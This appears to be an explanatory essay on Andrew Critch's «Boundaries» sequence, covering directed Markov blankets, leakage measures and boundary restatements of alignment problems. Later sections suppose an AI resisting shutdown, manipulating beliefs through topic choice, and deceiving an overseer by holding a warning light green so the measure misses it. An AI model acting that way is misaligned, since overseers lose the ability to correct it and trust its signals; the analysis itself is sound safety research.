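# Andrew Critch's «Boundaries», Part 3: Directed Markov Blankets and Alignment Problems

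## What Critch wanted to define, and the probability it needs

«Boundaries» is a sequence of four posts that Andrew Critch published in 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Critch is a mathematician who earned his PhD at Berkeley, applying algebraic geometry to causal inference and machine learning, and later became a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The sequence is about what separates a living thing, or a group of living things, from its surroundings, and why others should respect that separation. On its index page, Critch planned to start with a gap in game theory, move on to problems in the effective altruism movement (which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and gaps in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), and end with the risk of human extinction.

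Part 1, from July 2022, dealt with bargaining. Bargaining theories predict a deal partly from what each side would get if the talks failed, which economists call the disagreement point. Critch argued that the usual axioms of utility theory do not determine this point, and that in real life something has to protect it. A person who can go home and mind their own business has a stable fallback, unless their opponent can follow them home. In Part 2, from August 2022, he turned to effective altruism and traced several of its troubles, such as burnout and plans to save the world by one drastic unilateral act, to a habit of ignoring the boundaries of social systems.

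Those two posts relied on examples and an informal description. Part 3a (October 2022) gives the mathematical definition, and Part 3b (14 December 2022) applies it to eight alignment problems. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a reading list with updates into January 2024, lists no later part.

### A living system in four clauses

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, starts from a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. Each separates the inside of some living system from the outside, where "living system" covers the family behind the fence and the nation behind the border as well as the cell. He then defines a living system by four properties:

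- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) It has a subsystem, its boundary, which approximately causally separates another subsystem, its viscera, from the rest of the world.
- (c) The state of the boundary divides into active features, which direct causal influence outward, and passive features, which direct it inward.
- (d) The boundary and viscera together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates properties (a) to (d).

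Clause (d) is deliberately self-referential. For Critch, a living system acts so as to remain the kind of thing that acts this way. He cares about such systems partly because things that decide in favour of their own continuation tend to last, so the world contains more of them. The definition also relies mostly on clause (d) to distinguish a bacterium from a pebble, since a pebble too has an inside, a surface and surroundings. Whether the clause is enough to distinguish them depends on what counts as a decision, which Critch's formal version interprets broadly.

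A cell illustrates the four parts of Critch's division. The viscera (V) are the state of everything inside the cell, including the nucleus, the proteins and the chemistry of the fluid. The active boundary (A) is the features of the membrane that the interior mainly controls, such as pumps that push molecules out, and Critch interprets these as the cell's actions. The passive boundary (P) is the features that the surroundings mainly control, such as receptors with a hormone bound to them, and he interprets these as the cell's perceptions. The environment (E) is everything else, however distant. Each letter stands for the full physical detail of its part, not for the cell's representation of its surroundings or a scientist's simplified model of the cell. The parts don't have to be regions of space, so Critch can also speak of boundaries between social groups.

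### Four ideas from probability

Clause (b) speaks of approximate causal separation. Making that exact takes some standard probability theory.

A *Markov chain* is a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. In snakes and ladders, the chance of landing on square 40 with the next throw depends on where the counter is now, not on how it got there. Critch models the whole world as a Markov chain. He writes W for the world state, a complete description of the world at one time step, and assumes a rule that gives the probability of every possible next world state given the current one. He knows that this leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but does not think the omission makes the concept useless.

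Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if learning one tells you nothing more about the other once you know the third. In symbols, p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z). Two colleagues who take the same train tend to be late on the same days, but if you already know that the train was late, learning that one of them is late tells you nothing more about the other. Knowing a third variable can also make two independent variables dependent. Rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler may be independent, but if you find the lawn wet and then learn that it has not rained, you will suspect the sprinkler.

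A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables it surrounds independent of all the others. The term comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1988 work on diagrams whose arrows run from "parent" variables to the "children" that depend on them. In such a diagram, the smallest blanket around a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, as Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues explain in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Suppose low pressure brings rain, rain and the sprinkler both wet the lawn, and a wet lawn makes the dog muddy. The blanket around "rain" is the pressure, the lawn and the sprinkler. The sprinkler belongs in it because, once we know the lawn is wet, learning whether the sprinkler ran changes the probability of rain. Someone who knows all three learns nothing more about the rain by inspecting the dog.

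Real separations are never perfect, so Critch needs a measure of how far two variables fall short of conditional independence. *Conditional mutual information*, which he writes Mut(X; Y | Z), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces your uncertainty about X when you already know Z. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose a guard in a closed room sees the street only on a camera screen and writes down what happens there. Somebody tosses a coin in view of the camera. Given the screen, the coin and the guard's notes share 0 bits, because once you know what was on the screen, learning how the coin landed doesn't help you predict the notes. Then somebody tosses a second coin outside the camera's view, and the guard hears the result through a crack in the wall and writes it down too. Given the screen, the street and the notes now share 1 bit. If the guard mishears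 one time in four, they share only about 0.19 bits.

Critch wants to detect leaks like the crack in the wall. Infiltration measures the information that leaks inward past the boundary, and exfiltration measures what leaks outward. Both are conditional mutual informations, and the boundary is perfect when both are zero. Critch calls the whole construction an approximate directed Markov blanket, "directed" because it has an outward channel (A) and an inward one (P).

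### Boundaries before preferences

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, wants boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences. He deliberately avoids the simpler theory that people prefer to have their skin, homes and countries left intact, and that others should respect these preferences like any others. He argues that a preference is subjective and outsiders can only infer it from behaviour, whereas a boundary is a pattern in the flow of information, which different parties can often observe "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables". For example, two parents may disagree about what is good for their daughter and still agree about whether somebody has been reading her diary. Because different parties can observe the same boundary, Critch expects boundaries to have a special role in bargaining and social contracts.

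The argument is appealing, but it assumes that the parties already agree on what to count. In the example of the guard, only an observer who includes the second coin among the variables will find the missing bit. Mutual information also depends on a probability distribution, so two observers with different distributions can get different numbers from the same scene. Counting does not settle a disagreement over which variables to measure, though that disagreement may well be easier to settle than one over what people want.

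In Critch's sense, a boundary can be crossed and still be respected. He imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision process keeps running and is what opens Bailey's membrane, the exchange is not a violation. Critch hypothesizes that when living systems of fairly arbitrary kinds form colonies, standard protocols for this sort of respect tend to emerge among them. He calls respect for boundaries a possible "Schelling" concept, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people converge, without communicating, on options that stand out. Mutual information and causation mean much the same to everyone, he reasons, so norms that parties can express in those terms should win wider agreement than norms built on one party's peculiar tastes.

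Critch labels this passage speculation and adds, "I think there's a theorem here," but he does not state one in either post. A theorem would need a model of many interacting systems, a definition of a norm within that model, and a proof that boundary-respecting norms win out over others. In March 2023 he returned to the theme in an essay about which human values might be common among civilisations that can only reason about one another and never make contact. He wrote that values to do with respecting boundaries "are probably pretty normal" among them, in a passage reproduced in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. This extends the hunch to those civilisations without adding evidence for it.

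Critch's one real-world case is the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. He regards the scientific establishment as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and the report as an unusually direct statement that such an intelligence must respect individual people's autonomy, meaning their ability to make decisions. The report illustrates the norm well, since informed consent is a good example of a boundary that opens by its owner's decision. But it is weak support for the conjecture, because human beings wrote it to restrain a human institution, and that is little evidence of what arbitrary colonies of organisms would arrive at. A commenter under the post had a different worry, that Critch takes boundaries as the default and their opening as the exception. A baby begins inside its mother and acquires boundaries over years, and a theory of how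 such norms arise would have to explain that too.

### Pearl, Garrabrant and Friston

Most of the parts existed before 2022. The blanket and the causal diagrams come from Pearl. The *Cartesian frame* (2020) comes from Scott Garrabrant, who researches the mathematical foundations of agency. It describes a world by listing the ways an agent and its environment could each be, and which world results from each pair. If the agent can carry an umbrella or leave it at home, and the environment can be wet or dry, the frame has four possible worlds. Critch describes his formalism as much like a Cartesian frame extended through time, with the agent further divided into boundary and viscera. He also drops the word "agent", because many living things are not very agentic.

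*Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) distinguishes two ideas that the word "boundary" tends to blur. One is dividing the objects in the world, with some atoms inside and the others outside. The other is factoring the world's possible states, so that each full state combines a state of the inside with a state of the outside. Any division of objects yields a factoring of states, but the reverse does not hold. Garrabrant thinks we need the second, since genes, memes and algorithms have no atoms of their own to divide from the rest. Critch replied that he wants "boundary" to cover both, because social boundaries are hard to express in terms of particles, and Garrabrant accepted that. Garrabrant's account had treated inside and outside symmetrically, so a boundary that screens the viscera from the environment equally screens the environment from the viscera. In a comment on Part 3a, he said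 the post had made clear to him how important a mistake this was, and he singled out the direction of the arrows as the post's improvement on his thinking.

The closest predecessor is Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) divides the world into internal, external, sensory and active states, which correspond to Critch's V, E, P and A. The two schemes rule out the same direct influences: between inside and outside in either direction, from the outside onto the active states, and from the inside onto the sensory states. On Friston's account, the surface of a cell can be a Markov blanket, but a candle flame cannot have one because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interaction almost at once. Critch reports finishing his second draft before he came across a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston with a diagram nearly identical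 to his own.

They differ over what follows from having a blanket. Friston argues that any system with a Markov blanket will appear to minimise a statistical quantity called free energy if it settles into a stable long-run pattern. A system's *surprise* at a sensation is the negative logarithm of that sensation's probability, so rarer sensations are more surprising. Free energy is surprise plus a penalty for the gap between the beliefs that the internal states encode about the outside and the best beliefs that the available evidence supports. The penalty is never negative, so surprise can't exceed free energy, and reducing free energy limits surprise. A system with a stable long-run pattern drifts, on average, back towards the states it usually occupies, and Friston shows that one can redescribe this drift as inference about a hidden outside world.

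Critch thinks it is a crucial mistake to treat organisms as minimisers of free energy, and gives three reasons. First, he says many organisms are better described as satisficers, which stop at good enough, than as optimisers. This counts against the textbook's picture of an organism with an objective to minimise, but less against the 2013 paper's weaker claim that systems will *appear* to minimise free energy, since a satisficer might appear to do so too. Second, he says that assuming energy minimisation overlooks bargains by which organisms could save energy together and spend it on other goals. As worded, this seems to confuse free energy in the statistical sense with the energy an organism burns. His third and deepest reason is that organisms persist, he suggests, because they tend to keep themselves going as decision-makers, not because they keep surprise low. Clause (d) builds that view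 into the definition. Critch offers it as a different guess from Friston's about what life conserves, and has no experiment to support it over Friston's account.

Bruineberg and colleagues criticize Friston on different grounds, and some of their criticism also applies to Critch. They point out that Pearl's blankets are features of a statistical model, useful for working out which variables one may ignore, whereas Friston's later work treats the blanket as a real border between organism and world. They call the two versions "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and argue that the scientific credibility of the first does not automatically transfer to the second. Anyone who wants to use the mathematics to determine where an organism ends has to add metaphysical premises, and the answer then depends mostly on those premises.

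Critch is more open about his premises than the writers they criticise. He stipulates a world with a true transition rule, allows the separation to be approximate, and adds decision-making as a separate clause instead of deriving it from the blanket. But he defines W as the entire world in full detail, which makes his boundary a feature of the world itself, and nobody can count bits over the entire world. Anyone who applies the definition to a cell or a country will have to choose a manageable set of variables and count bits among those, so the blanket they find will be a Pearl blanket, a feature of their model.

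## Specifying a boundary and measuring what leaks through it

To apply Critch's definition to a cell, a household or a simulated creature, someone who has chosen variables to describe it must sort them into viscera, actions, perceptions and environment, choose a probability distribution over histories, and compute two numbers that measure leakage across the boundary. They must do this before they can ask whether the system follows a decision rule and whether it survives.

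### Dividing the world state into four

Critch requires a bijective map from world states W to combinations of V, A, P and E, so each world state gives exactly one combination and each combination comes from exactly one world state. The map therefore loses no information, since two different worlds can't give the same combination. It also can't record the same thing twice. If both A and P included a membrane's temperature, the combination with 37 degrees in A and 20 degrees in P would match no possible world, and the map wouldn't be bijective. The same map must apply at every time step, which is a problem for anything that moves.

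Critch's map first splits W into viscera, boundary and environment, and then splits the boundary into A and P. In the comments under *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Garrabrant objected to the second split. He would define the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Together these would cover the boundary, but they might overlap, which Critch's bijection rules out. Garrabrant accepts overlaps more generally, and in *Boundaries vs Frames* he treats the whole boundary as the region that inside and outside share.

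Critch replied that his wording already allows for mixed cases, since A only has to be *primarily* under the control of the viscera. Given a list of very fine-grained boundary features, he would use the Shapley value to decide how much V and E each control every feature, and assign the feature accordingly. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the credit for a joint result by averaging how much each contributor adds over every possible order of joining. Critch does not say how he would measure control, but bits of information would work. Suppose V alone gives 0.2 bits about the next state of a receptor, E alone gives 0.6, and both together give 1. V adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. E's share is 0.7, so the receptor goes into P.

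Garrabrant admitted that he had been responding to an older draft, and narrowed his complaint to the forced split of the boundary into A and P, which he called "especially unrealistic". He agreed that a rule like Critch's produces a clean split by definition, but doubted that the resulting categories are natural. Some parts of a boundary will seem to be controlled by both sides, or by neither.

Another approach is to derive A and P from how the system behaves. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) define the sensory and active variables as summaries that keep the differences in one part of a system that affect the other. They show that every random process with two parts has a blanket of this kind. Anyone who wants to compute a blanket can therefore count on one existing, but its existence tells you little about the system. They find that the blanket's usefulness as a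 description of perception and action varies with how integrated the two parts are. The method also requires someone to divide the world into two parts first.

### Two formulas

Critch's formula for infiltration, the inward leak, is:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

In words: you already know the system's present viscera, actions and perceptions. How many more bits would the present environment tell you about its next viscera and actions? You compute this for each time step t, under a history distribution φ, and combine the results with an aggregation function, Agg. Critch suggests an average, a discounted average or a maximum. Exfiltration is the mirror image:

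Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

This measures how many more bits you would learn about the next perceptions and environment from the viscera if you already knew the present actions, perceptions and environment.

Together, the formulas test for the direct influences that Critch rules out, which are those of E on V or A and those of V on P or E. All other influences are allowed. A perception can trigger an action directly, as in a reflex, and any amount of information can come in through P without adding to infiltration. So a cell that takes in a poison through its ordinary channels can have an infiltration of 0. Neither formula measures whether the system agreed to let something in.

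The formulas also help clarify the disagreement between Garrabrant and Critch. Suppose a gate in a membrane opens exactly when the inside and the outside are in different states, and each side's state is as unpredictable as a coin toss. You can't predict the gate any better by knowing one side's state, but you can predict it exactly by knowing both, so the Shapley shares are equal. If you put the gate in A, the environment's effect on it counts as 1 bit of infiltration. If you put it in P, the interior's effect on it counts as 1 bit of exfiltration. Garrabrant is right that such a feature has no natural place, but the problem is at least measured as a leak instead of being hidden by the choice of label.

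### A world of four bits

Critch gives no numerical example, so the following toy world is not his. V, A, P and E are one bit each, and E is a new fair coin toss at every step. Normally, P copies E's value from the previous step, V copies P's and A copies V's, so information from outside takes two steps to reach the interior through P. But with probability q, V copies E directly and ignores P.

To find the infiltration, note first that the next A is just the present V, which the observer already knows. Only the next V matters. Without seeing E, the observer expects V to match the present P with probability 1 − q/2, because even a direct copy of E will match P half the time. That leaves an uncertainty of h(q/2) bits, where h(x) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty in bits of an event with probability x. Now let the observer see E. If E equals P, which happens half the time, V is certain.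 If they differ, V follows E with probability q, and the uncertainty is h(q). So the infiltration at each step is

h(q/2) − h(q)/2.

Infiltration is 0 bits at q = 0, 0.052 at q = 0.1, 0.311 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 1. Exfiltration is 0 throughout, since V never affects P or E. If you repair V and let P copy V with probability q, exfiltration takes these values and infiltration is 0 throughout.

The choice of Agg can greatly change the measured infiltration. If a boundary is perfect for 99 steps and fully open (q = 1) on the hundredth, the average infiltration is 0.01 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. A boundary with a 1 per cent chance of leaking at every step also leaks once, on average, over 100 steps, but its average and maximum are both only 0.005 bits, because the observer never knows which step is the leaky one. For a prison or a sealed laboratory, the maximum is probably the better measure,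 since one complete breach may defeat its purpose. A discounted average would give more weight to earlier breaches.

The length of the time step also affects the measured infiltration. Critch mentions that one could add a parameter for it and doesn't think this is crucial, but it is crucial in the toy world. If q = 0, the boundary is perfect, yet observing the world only at every second step gives a measured infiltration of 1 bit. E's value seems to pass directly into V because P held it only at the unobserved step in between. Anyone who samples a real system too slowly will likewise measure leaks that don't exist.

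James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, warn against reading measures like this as the amount of information that moved from one place to another. They take a series X of fair coin tosses and a series Y whose next value is 1 exactly when the present X and Y differ. Transfer entropy, the standard measure, is a conditional mutual information like Critch's, and it gives a flow of 1 bit per step from X to Y. Yet the past of X alone does not help predict Y. Only X and Y together do, so the bit can't be attributed to either series alone. Likewise, an infiltration of 1 bit does not show that somebody inside Critch's boundary could read the state of the outside world. The objection is weaker against infiltration as a test of separation, since an interior that flips whenever an outside coin lands heads is not separate from the coin.

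### Which histories to count

Both formulas depend on φ, the history distribution. In the toy world with q = 1, V copies E at every step, so the boundary does nothing, however E is distributed. Yet infiltration is 1 bit with a fair coin, 0.08 bits if the coin lands heads 99 times in 100, and 0 if E never varies, because a constant carries no information.

Repetition can also hide a leak. If the coin is tossed only once, at the start, P has the same value as E from the next step on. An observer who sees P then learns nothing more from E, so infiltration is 0 even though V still copies E directly. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) object to conditional mutual information as a general measure of causal strength for this reason: when one cause is a copy of another, the measure is 0 even if the influence is strong. They also distinguish factual influence,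 which mutual information captures, from potential influence, which they equate with channel capacity, the largest mutual information obtainable by choosing the inputs freely. For the broken boundary, this capacity is 1 bit however the coin behaves. Janzing and colleagues prefer to measure factual influence, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to learn from sparse data. But those inputs matter to someone who wants to know whether a boundary would hold under attack.

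Dalcy, a LessWrong user, planned to compute Critch's quantities with neural networks but gave up in 2024 over the choice of φ. Dalcy had intended to test the approach in Lenia, a simulated world in which lifelike patterns move over a continuous surface according to a local rule. In *Lenia*, Chan (2018) reports more than 400 "species" of these patterns. A robust *glider*, a pattern that keeps its shape as it travels, seems to have a boundary because we can imagine shooting at it and seeing it stay mostly intact. If φ describes a glider drifting through an otherwise empty world, infiltration will be low for the glider, but Dalcy suspects that it will also be low for many other ways of dividing up the scene, because so little happens. Dalcy calls this "accidental boundary-ness". A φ that includes bullets and encounters with other patterns would rule out these accidental boundaries, but someone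 would have to decide which bullets and encounters to include, and that choice seems subjective.

Critch partly answers this with a model in which an initial distribution and the transition rule determine φ, and Dalcy allows that our physical world may have one true φ that everyone could agree on. That doesn't help a person running a simulation, who has to choose the starting patterns, or a biologist with a few hours of recordings. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a program that looks for approximate blankets in data from simulated agents. The program had a practical version of the problem. It tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, and Zarncke altered the simulated agents to change state more often.

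Dalcy's remedy is to start from the stable mechanisms of a world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food, and experiment to find what affects what. This follows *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper on identifying agents, whose method includes a test for causal arrows. To test whether X directly affects Y, you set every variable except Y by intervention, change only X, and see whether the distribution of Y changes. For Critch's boundary, you would fix V, A and P, switch E from heads to tails, and watch the next V and A. In the toy world with q = 1, V changes with E at once, even if E would never have changed by itself.

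Interventions find leaks that passive data cannot show, so Dalcy is probably right to prefer them for simulations, where they are easy to run. But the experimenter still has to restrict the test to realistic conditions, and deciding what is realistic takes much the same judgement that went into φ. Without that restriction, every real boundary would fail, because the test draws an arrow if any setting makes a difference, and some setting always will. A cell membrane, for example, would not survive 3,000 degrees. The test also gives only an arrow or no arrow, so calling a separation approximate still requires a number for its strength.

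### Decision rules and survival

Critch describes the system's behaviour with a *decision rule*, r, which takes the present viscera, action and perception and gives probabilities for the next viscera and action. It doesn't predict the next perception, because that depends mainly on the environment, E. In reality the next viscera and action may also depend on E, so the true probabilities, which Critch writes as T, take E into account, while r does not. A *situation rule* predicts the next perception and environment from the present action, perception and environment, leaving out the viscera.

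*Description error* measures how badly r predicts what the system does, not how well the system decides, so a rule that accurately describes a reckless driver has a low error. Critch suggests two ways to compute it. The Wasserstein distance treats a slightly wrong prediction as a smaller mistake than a very wrong one, and it needs a natural notion of distance between states. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits of surprise from predicting with r when events follow T.

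The KL version has a simple relation to infiltration, though Critch does not spell it out. Let r* be the best rule that ignores E, which you get by averaging T over the environments that occur under φ. At each step,

average KL(T ‖ r) = infiltration + average KL(r* ‖ r).

This is because the logarithm of T/r is the sum of the logarithms of T/r* and r*/r. The average of the first term is the conditional mutual information in the formula for infiltration, and the average of the second is the rule's own misfit. In *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference*, Bansal, Poudel and Scott (2026) prove the general identity for statistical inference from a summary of the data, where part of the error comes from what the summary discards and part from poor use of what it keeps. Here the summary is (V, A, P), which discards E.

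Neither term can be negative, so a small error guarantees low infiltration. In the toy world with q = 0.1, the best rule has V copy P with probability 0.95, and its error is 0.05 bits, all of it infiltration. A rule that sets the probability at 0.8 has an error of 0.19 bits, of which 0.14 come from the rule's own inaccuracy. A rule on which V *always* copies P has an infinite error, because it gives zero probability to something that does happen. Low infiltration does not guarantee a small error. With q = 0 the boundary is perfect, but a rule that treats V as a coin toss still has an error of 1 bit.

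Critch assumes that the error is zero exactly when r agrees with T in every possible state. The average KL divergence meets that condition only if φ gives every state some probability. Suppose V copies E directly, but E is always heads under φ. The rule "V becomes heads" then has zero error, but it fails the first time E lands tails. A good fit, like low infiltration, applies only to the circumstances that φ covers.

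A rule is a *good fit* over an interval of time if its errors, aggregated over that interval, are small. Critch wants errors and infiltration to be aggregated in similar enough ways that a limit on one limits the other, for instance by averaging both or taking the maximum of both. Averaging the errors isn't enough if you care about the worst leak, because an average error of 0.01 bits over 100 steps could come from a single step with an error of 1 bit, at which the boundary might block nothing.

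Critch treats survival as the rule continuing to fit. A cell that bursts still obeys physics, but the rule that described the living cell no longer predicts what its contents will do. If r fits well over an interval, the boundary has held and the system's own states and actions have done little to undermine r, which Critch describes as making "sufficiently self-preserving choices". If the situation rule also fits well, the environment has been hospitable enough, and the system has what he calls a niche. This makes precise the circular clause (d) of his definition, which says that one effect of a living system following its rule is that the rule stays true of the system.

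The clause is easy to satisfy. When infiltration is zero, r* fits perfectly, so every system with a perfect boundary has a perfect decision rule that merely describes its own behaviour. A pebble comes close to this, with a rule that keeps its crystals where they are and warms it up when its surface warms up. That rule may keep fitting for a million years. Critch could exclude the pebble by restricting which rules count. He mentions a rule that updates beliefs and chooses among approximately optimal actions, and he thinks a satisficing rule is more realistic. But he says the choice isn't crucial, and he specifies only the rule's inputs and outputs.

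Under Kenton and colleagues' stricter test, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Their mouse on an icy floor heads right because the cheese is usually there, and it changes its habit once it learns that the cheese is now usually on the left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not adapt when the pipe gets wider, so it is not an agent, and the pebble would fail for the same reason. A thermostat also fails, unless one counts the designers who would have built it differently for a different heater. A bacterium with fixed responses would presumably pass only if one counts the evolution that produced it. So the test may exclude some of the less agentic organisms that Critch wants his definition to include.

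## Restating alignment problems as boundaries kept or violated

Critch's restatements depend on the difference between crossing a boundary and violating it, which the leak formulas don't measure. A crossing is a violation only if it does not respect the other system's decision rule.

### Crossing with permission

Critch's two paramecia pass this test, because each one's decision rule keeps running and opens its own membrane. David Dalrymple (davidad), a researcher whose AI safety plan would forbid AI systems to violate people's boundaries, gives a harder, human case in the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). A patient consents to have a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an AI protector whose only goal is to keep blades out of skin would stop the operation, and the patient could do nothing about it. To allow the operation, the protector needs a "boundary protocol", roughly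 an agreed procedure for opening a boundary. Dalrymple thinks Critch's full vision of such protocols would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries if it worked out. But he did not see how to fill in the mathematics, and hoped Critch could show how at a workshop.

The paramecium test doesn't obviously cover the surgeon. The patient is under anaesthetic, so the decision process that gave consent is not running when the surgeon cuts. The evidence of consent is a signed form, which belongs to the environment. An operation and a stabbing could have the same infiltration if the same blade cut the same tissue in the same way. A protocol would have to keep the patient's earlier permission in force during the operation and limit it to this surgeon and this tumour.

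Viruses pose the opposite problem. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) proposes that we could largely define an agent's safety as the preservation of its boundary. A commenter pointed out that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in. The cell also lets nutrients in, and the commenter could not explain the difference without mentioning preferences. By the paramecium test, neither entry is a violation, because the cell's own rule opens the membrane both times.

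Critch does not say whether respecting a decision rule means acting through it or leaving it intact afterwards. A virus acts through a cell's rule and then destroys it, so it respects the rule in the first sense but not in the second. Critch could say that the rule has to survive, meaning that it still describes how the cell behaves. That would allow a cell to take in sugar and would count a viral takeover as a violation. But if every crossing that ends a decision rule is a violation, then so is euthanasia, even when the patient has asked for it. A commenter under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* raised that case, and also asked which toxins one may feed to somebody and in what quantity, since we all expose one another to carbon dioxide by breathing.

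A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* objected to treating closed boundaries as the default, comparing them to cars that take us places so well that we have forgotten to get out. A dying person may lose agency over years, just as a baby gains it, and a theory of violations has to account for how the protection fades. Two people locked in a tiny closet can't have personal space, but they still need a way to get along. The commenter would instead ask which boundaries suit a given situation and goal. A closed default is bad for a baby, who needs feeding long before it can consent to anything. It may still be safer for a powerful AI system, since a crossing that the system wrongly refuses can often happen later, while one that it wrongly makes may be irreversible.

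### The eight problems

Before writing Part 3b, Critch asked readers to vote on which of eight alignment problems he should analyse in depth. He instead covered all eight briefly and gave each an interest score based on the votes. The scores reflect only reader interest, not how serious each problem is or how well its restatement works.

| Problem | Restatement in terms of boundaries | Interest |
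|---|---|---|
| Preference plasticity: people's preferences change, so it is unclear which of them an AI should serve | When should people open up to influences that change what they want? | 12/12 |
| Mesa-optimizers: a trained model may itself be an optimizer, with goals its trainers did not intend | The model breaks the simplified picture of the world on which its trainers rely | 9/12 |
| Containment: confining an AI to a few restricted output channels | Put a boundary around the AI and define it by information flow | 7/12 |
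| Unscoped consequentialism: an AI that does whatever best serves its goal tends to resist correction and confinement | Give the AI a scope as well as a goal, with natural boundaries as the scope | 7/12 |
| Mild optimization: getting an AI to optimize no more than it has to | "Enough" usually means enough to keep a living system functioning | 7/12 |
| Counterfactuals: defining what would have happened if an AI had chosen differently | Change the active boundary (A) and let everything else work as usual | 6/12 |
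| Impact regularization: penalising an AI for harmful side effects | "Too much" often means violating a living system's boundary | 5/12 |
| Corrigibility: building an AI that cooperates when its creators correct it | The AI opens its own boundary and respects the one around people's decision to correct it | 3/12 |

Containment is the alignment problem that fits the formulas most closely. Critch advises defining an AI's box by information flow rather than by where we prefer the AI to stay. Some people argue from preferences that an aligned AI would not need a box, because it would stay where we want it. If V is the AI's internal state and A its approved outputs, exfiltration measures the information that gets out by any other route. It doesn't measure how the approved outputs affect the people who read them.

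For mild optimization, Critch's examples of "enough" are enough food for a person, enough money for a business, and enough highway repairs to prevent damage to cars and their passengers. His examples of "too much" include moving a company's money without permission and destroying a park to build a road. These standards work best when a task serves a living system that can fail, and help less with a task like writing a novel, where stopping early wouldn't cause any such system to fail.

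### Who opens to whom

Critch treats corrigibility, which concerns people changing AI systems, as nearly the mirror image of preference plasticity, which concerns AI systems changing people. A corrigible AI must let people reach into its workings to shut it down, stop an action before it happens, or rewrite its code. An incorrigible AI, on this view, defends its own boundary too well. A corrigible AI must also not interfere too much with people's thinking about whether to intervene. Garrabrant suggested this second requirement, which protects a boundary around the person.

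The restatement makes clear that corrigibility needs one boundary open and another closed, but it does not resolve the main difficulty. Critch says that a solution would prescribe how and when an AI should open up, but he does not offer a prescription. Nor does he explain why an AI with a goal would follow one, when being shut down usually prevents it from reaching the goal. Corrigibility is also in tension with clause (d) of his own definition, which describes a system that acts to keep its decision rule going, because a corrigible AI has to let engineers replace that rule.

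Infiltration also differs sharply between two ways of stopping an AI, a comparison Critch does not make. If a stop button sends a signal through the AI's ordinary inputs, and the AI's rule is to halt when the signal arrives, infiltration is zero. If an engineer overwrites the AI's memory directly, infiltration is positive, because the engineer's plans predict the change and the AI's present state, actions and perceptions don't. Developers most need to overwrite its memory when the AI's rule has gone wrong and it ignores the button. They would want low infiltration from everybody else and high infiltration from themselves when they choose, so they would have to separate authorised engineers from the rest of the environment, which the formula combines into E.

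Nobody has a standard for when preferences should change. For beliefs, Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Critch would like a comparable principle for preferences that we could ask AI systems to respect, and he wants to base it on something other than our preferences about our preferences. He starts by observing that people who want the same things get along more easily. He thinks much of what holds society together is that beliefs and preferences "slosh around" between people who live near one another. People often believe something just because those around them do, without reasoning that their neighbours are likely to know.

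The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan suggested in a comment that attention probably matters more, because people think about what those around them think about. Critch agreed that this might be the main route. He replied that if a group loves discussing the evidence for a claim and rarely discusses the evidence against it, its members will end up believing the claim too strongly. So an AI could shift what people believe just by choosing which topics they discuss.

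Critch argues that if we understood the pattern by which an embryo's cells open, close and build boundaries, we might find a principle for when people should let preferences flow in and out of themselves. He draws on the work of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies gap junctions, which are channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells. Critch credits Levin's work with showing how gap junctions let cells cooperate and make decisions as a group, and how they affect the formation and destruction of cancer.

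Levin's work on cells is a promising place to look for mechanisms by which individuals merge into a larger whole, but it is a doubtful guide to how far people should merge. The cells of an embryo share nearly all their genes, and many of them die on schedule so that the body takes the right shape. A society that treated its members that way would violate the autonomy that Critch wants boundaries to protect.

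### Deception through the front door

Critch's second requirement for corrigibility forbids an AI from diminishing people's autonomy by "messing with the human's perceptions, actions, or viscera". Deceiving an overseer about whether the AI needs correction is a clear example of such interference. Yet a simple check, which is not in Critch's posts, shows that this deception adds nothing to infiltration.

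Suppose an overseer watches a warning light and presses a stop button when it turns red. The light is the overseer's perception (P), and the AI's faults are part of the environment (E). If the light is accurate, the overseer's next thoughts (V) and actions (A) depend on E only through P, so infiltration is zero. If the AI instead keeps the light green whatever happens, the overseer's next thoughts and actions still depend only on the present V, A and P. Infiltration is therefore still zero, even though the faulty AI keeps running.

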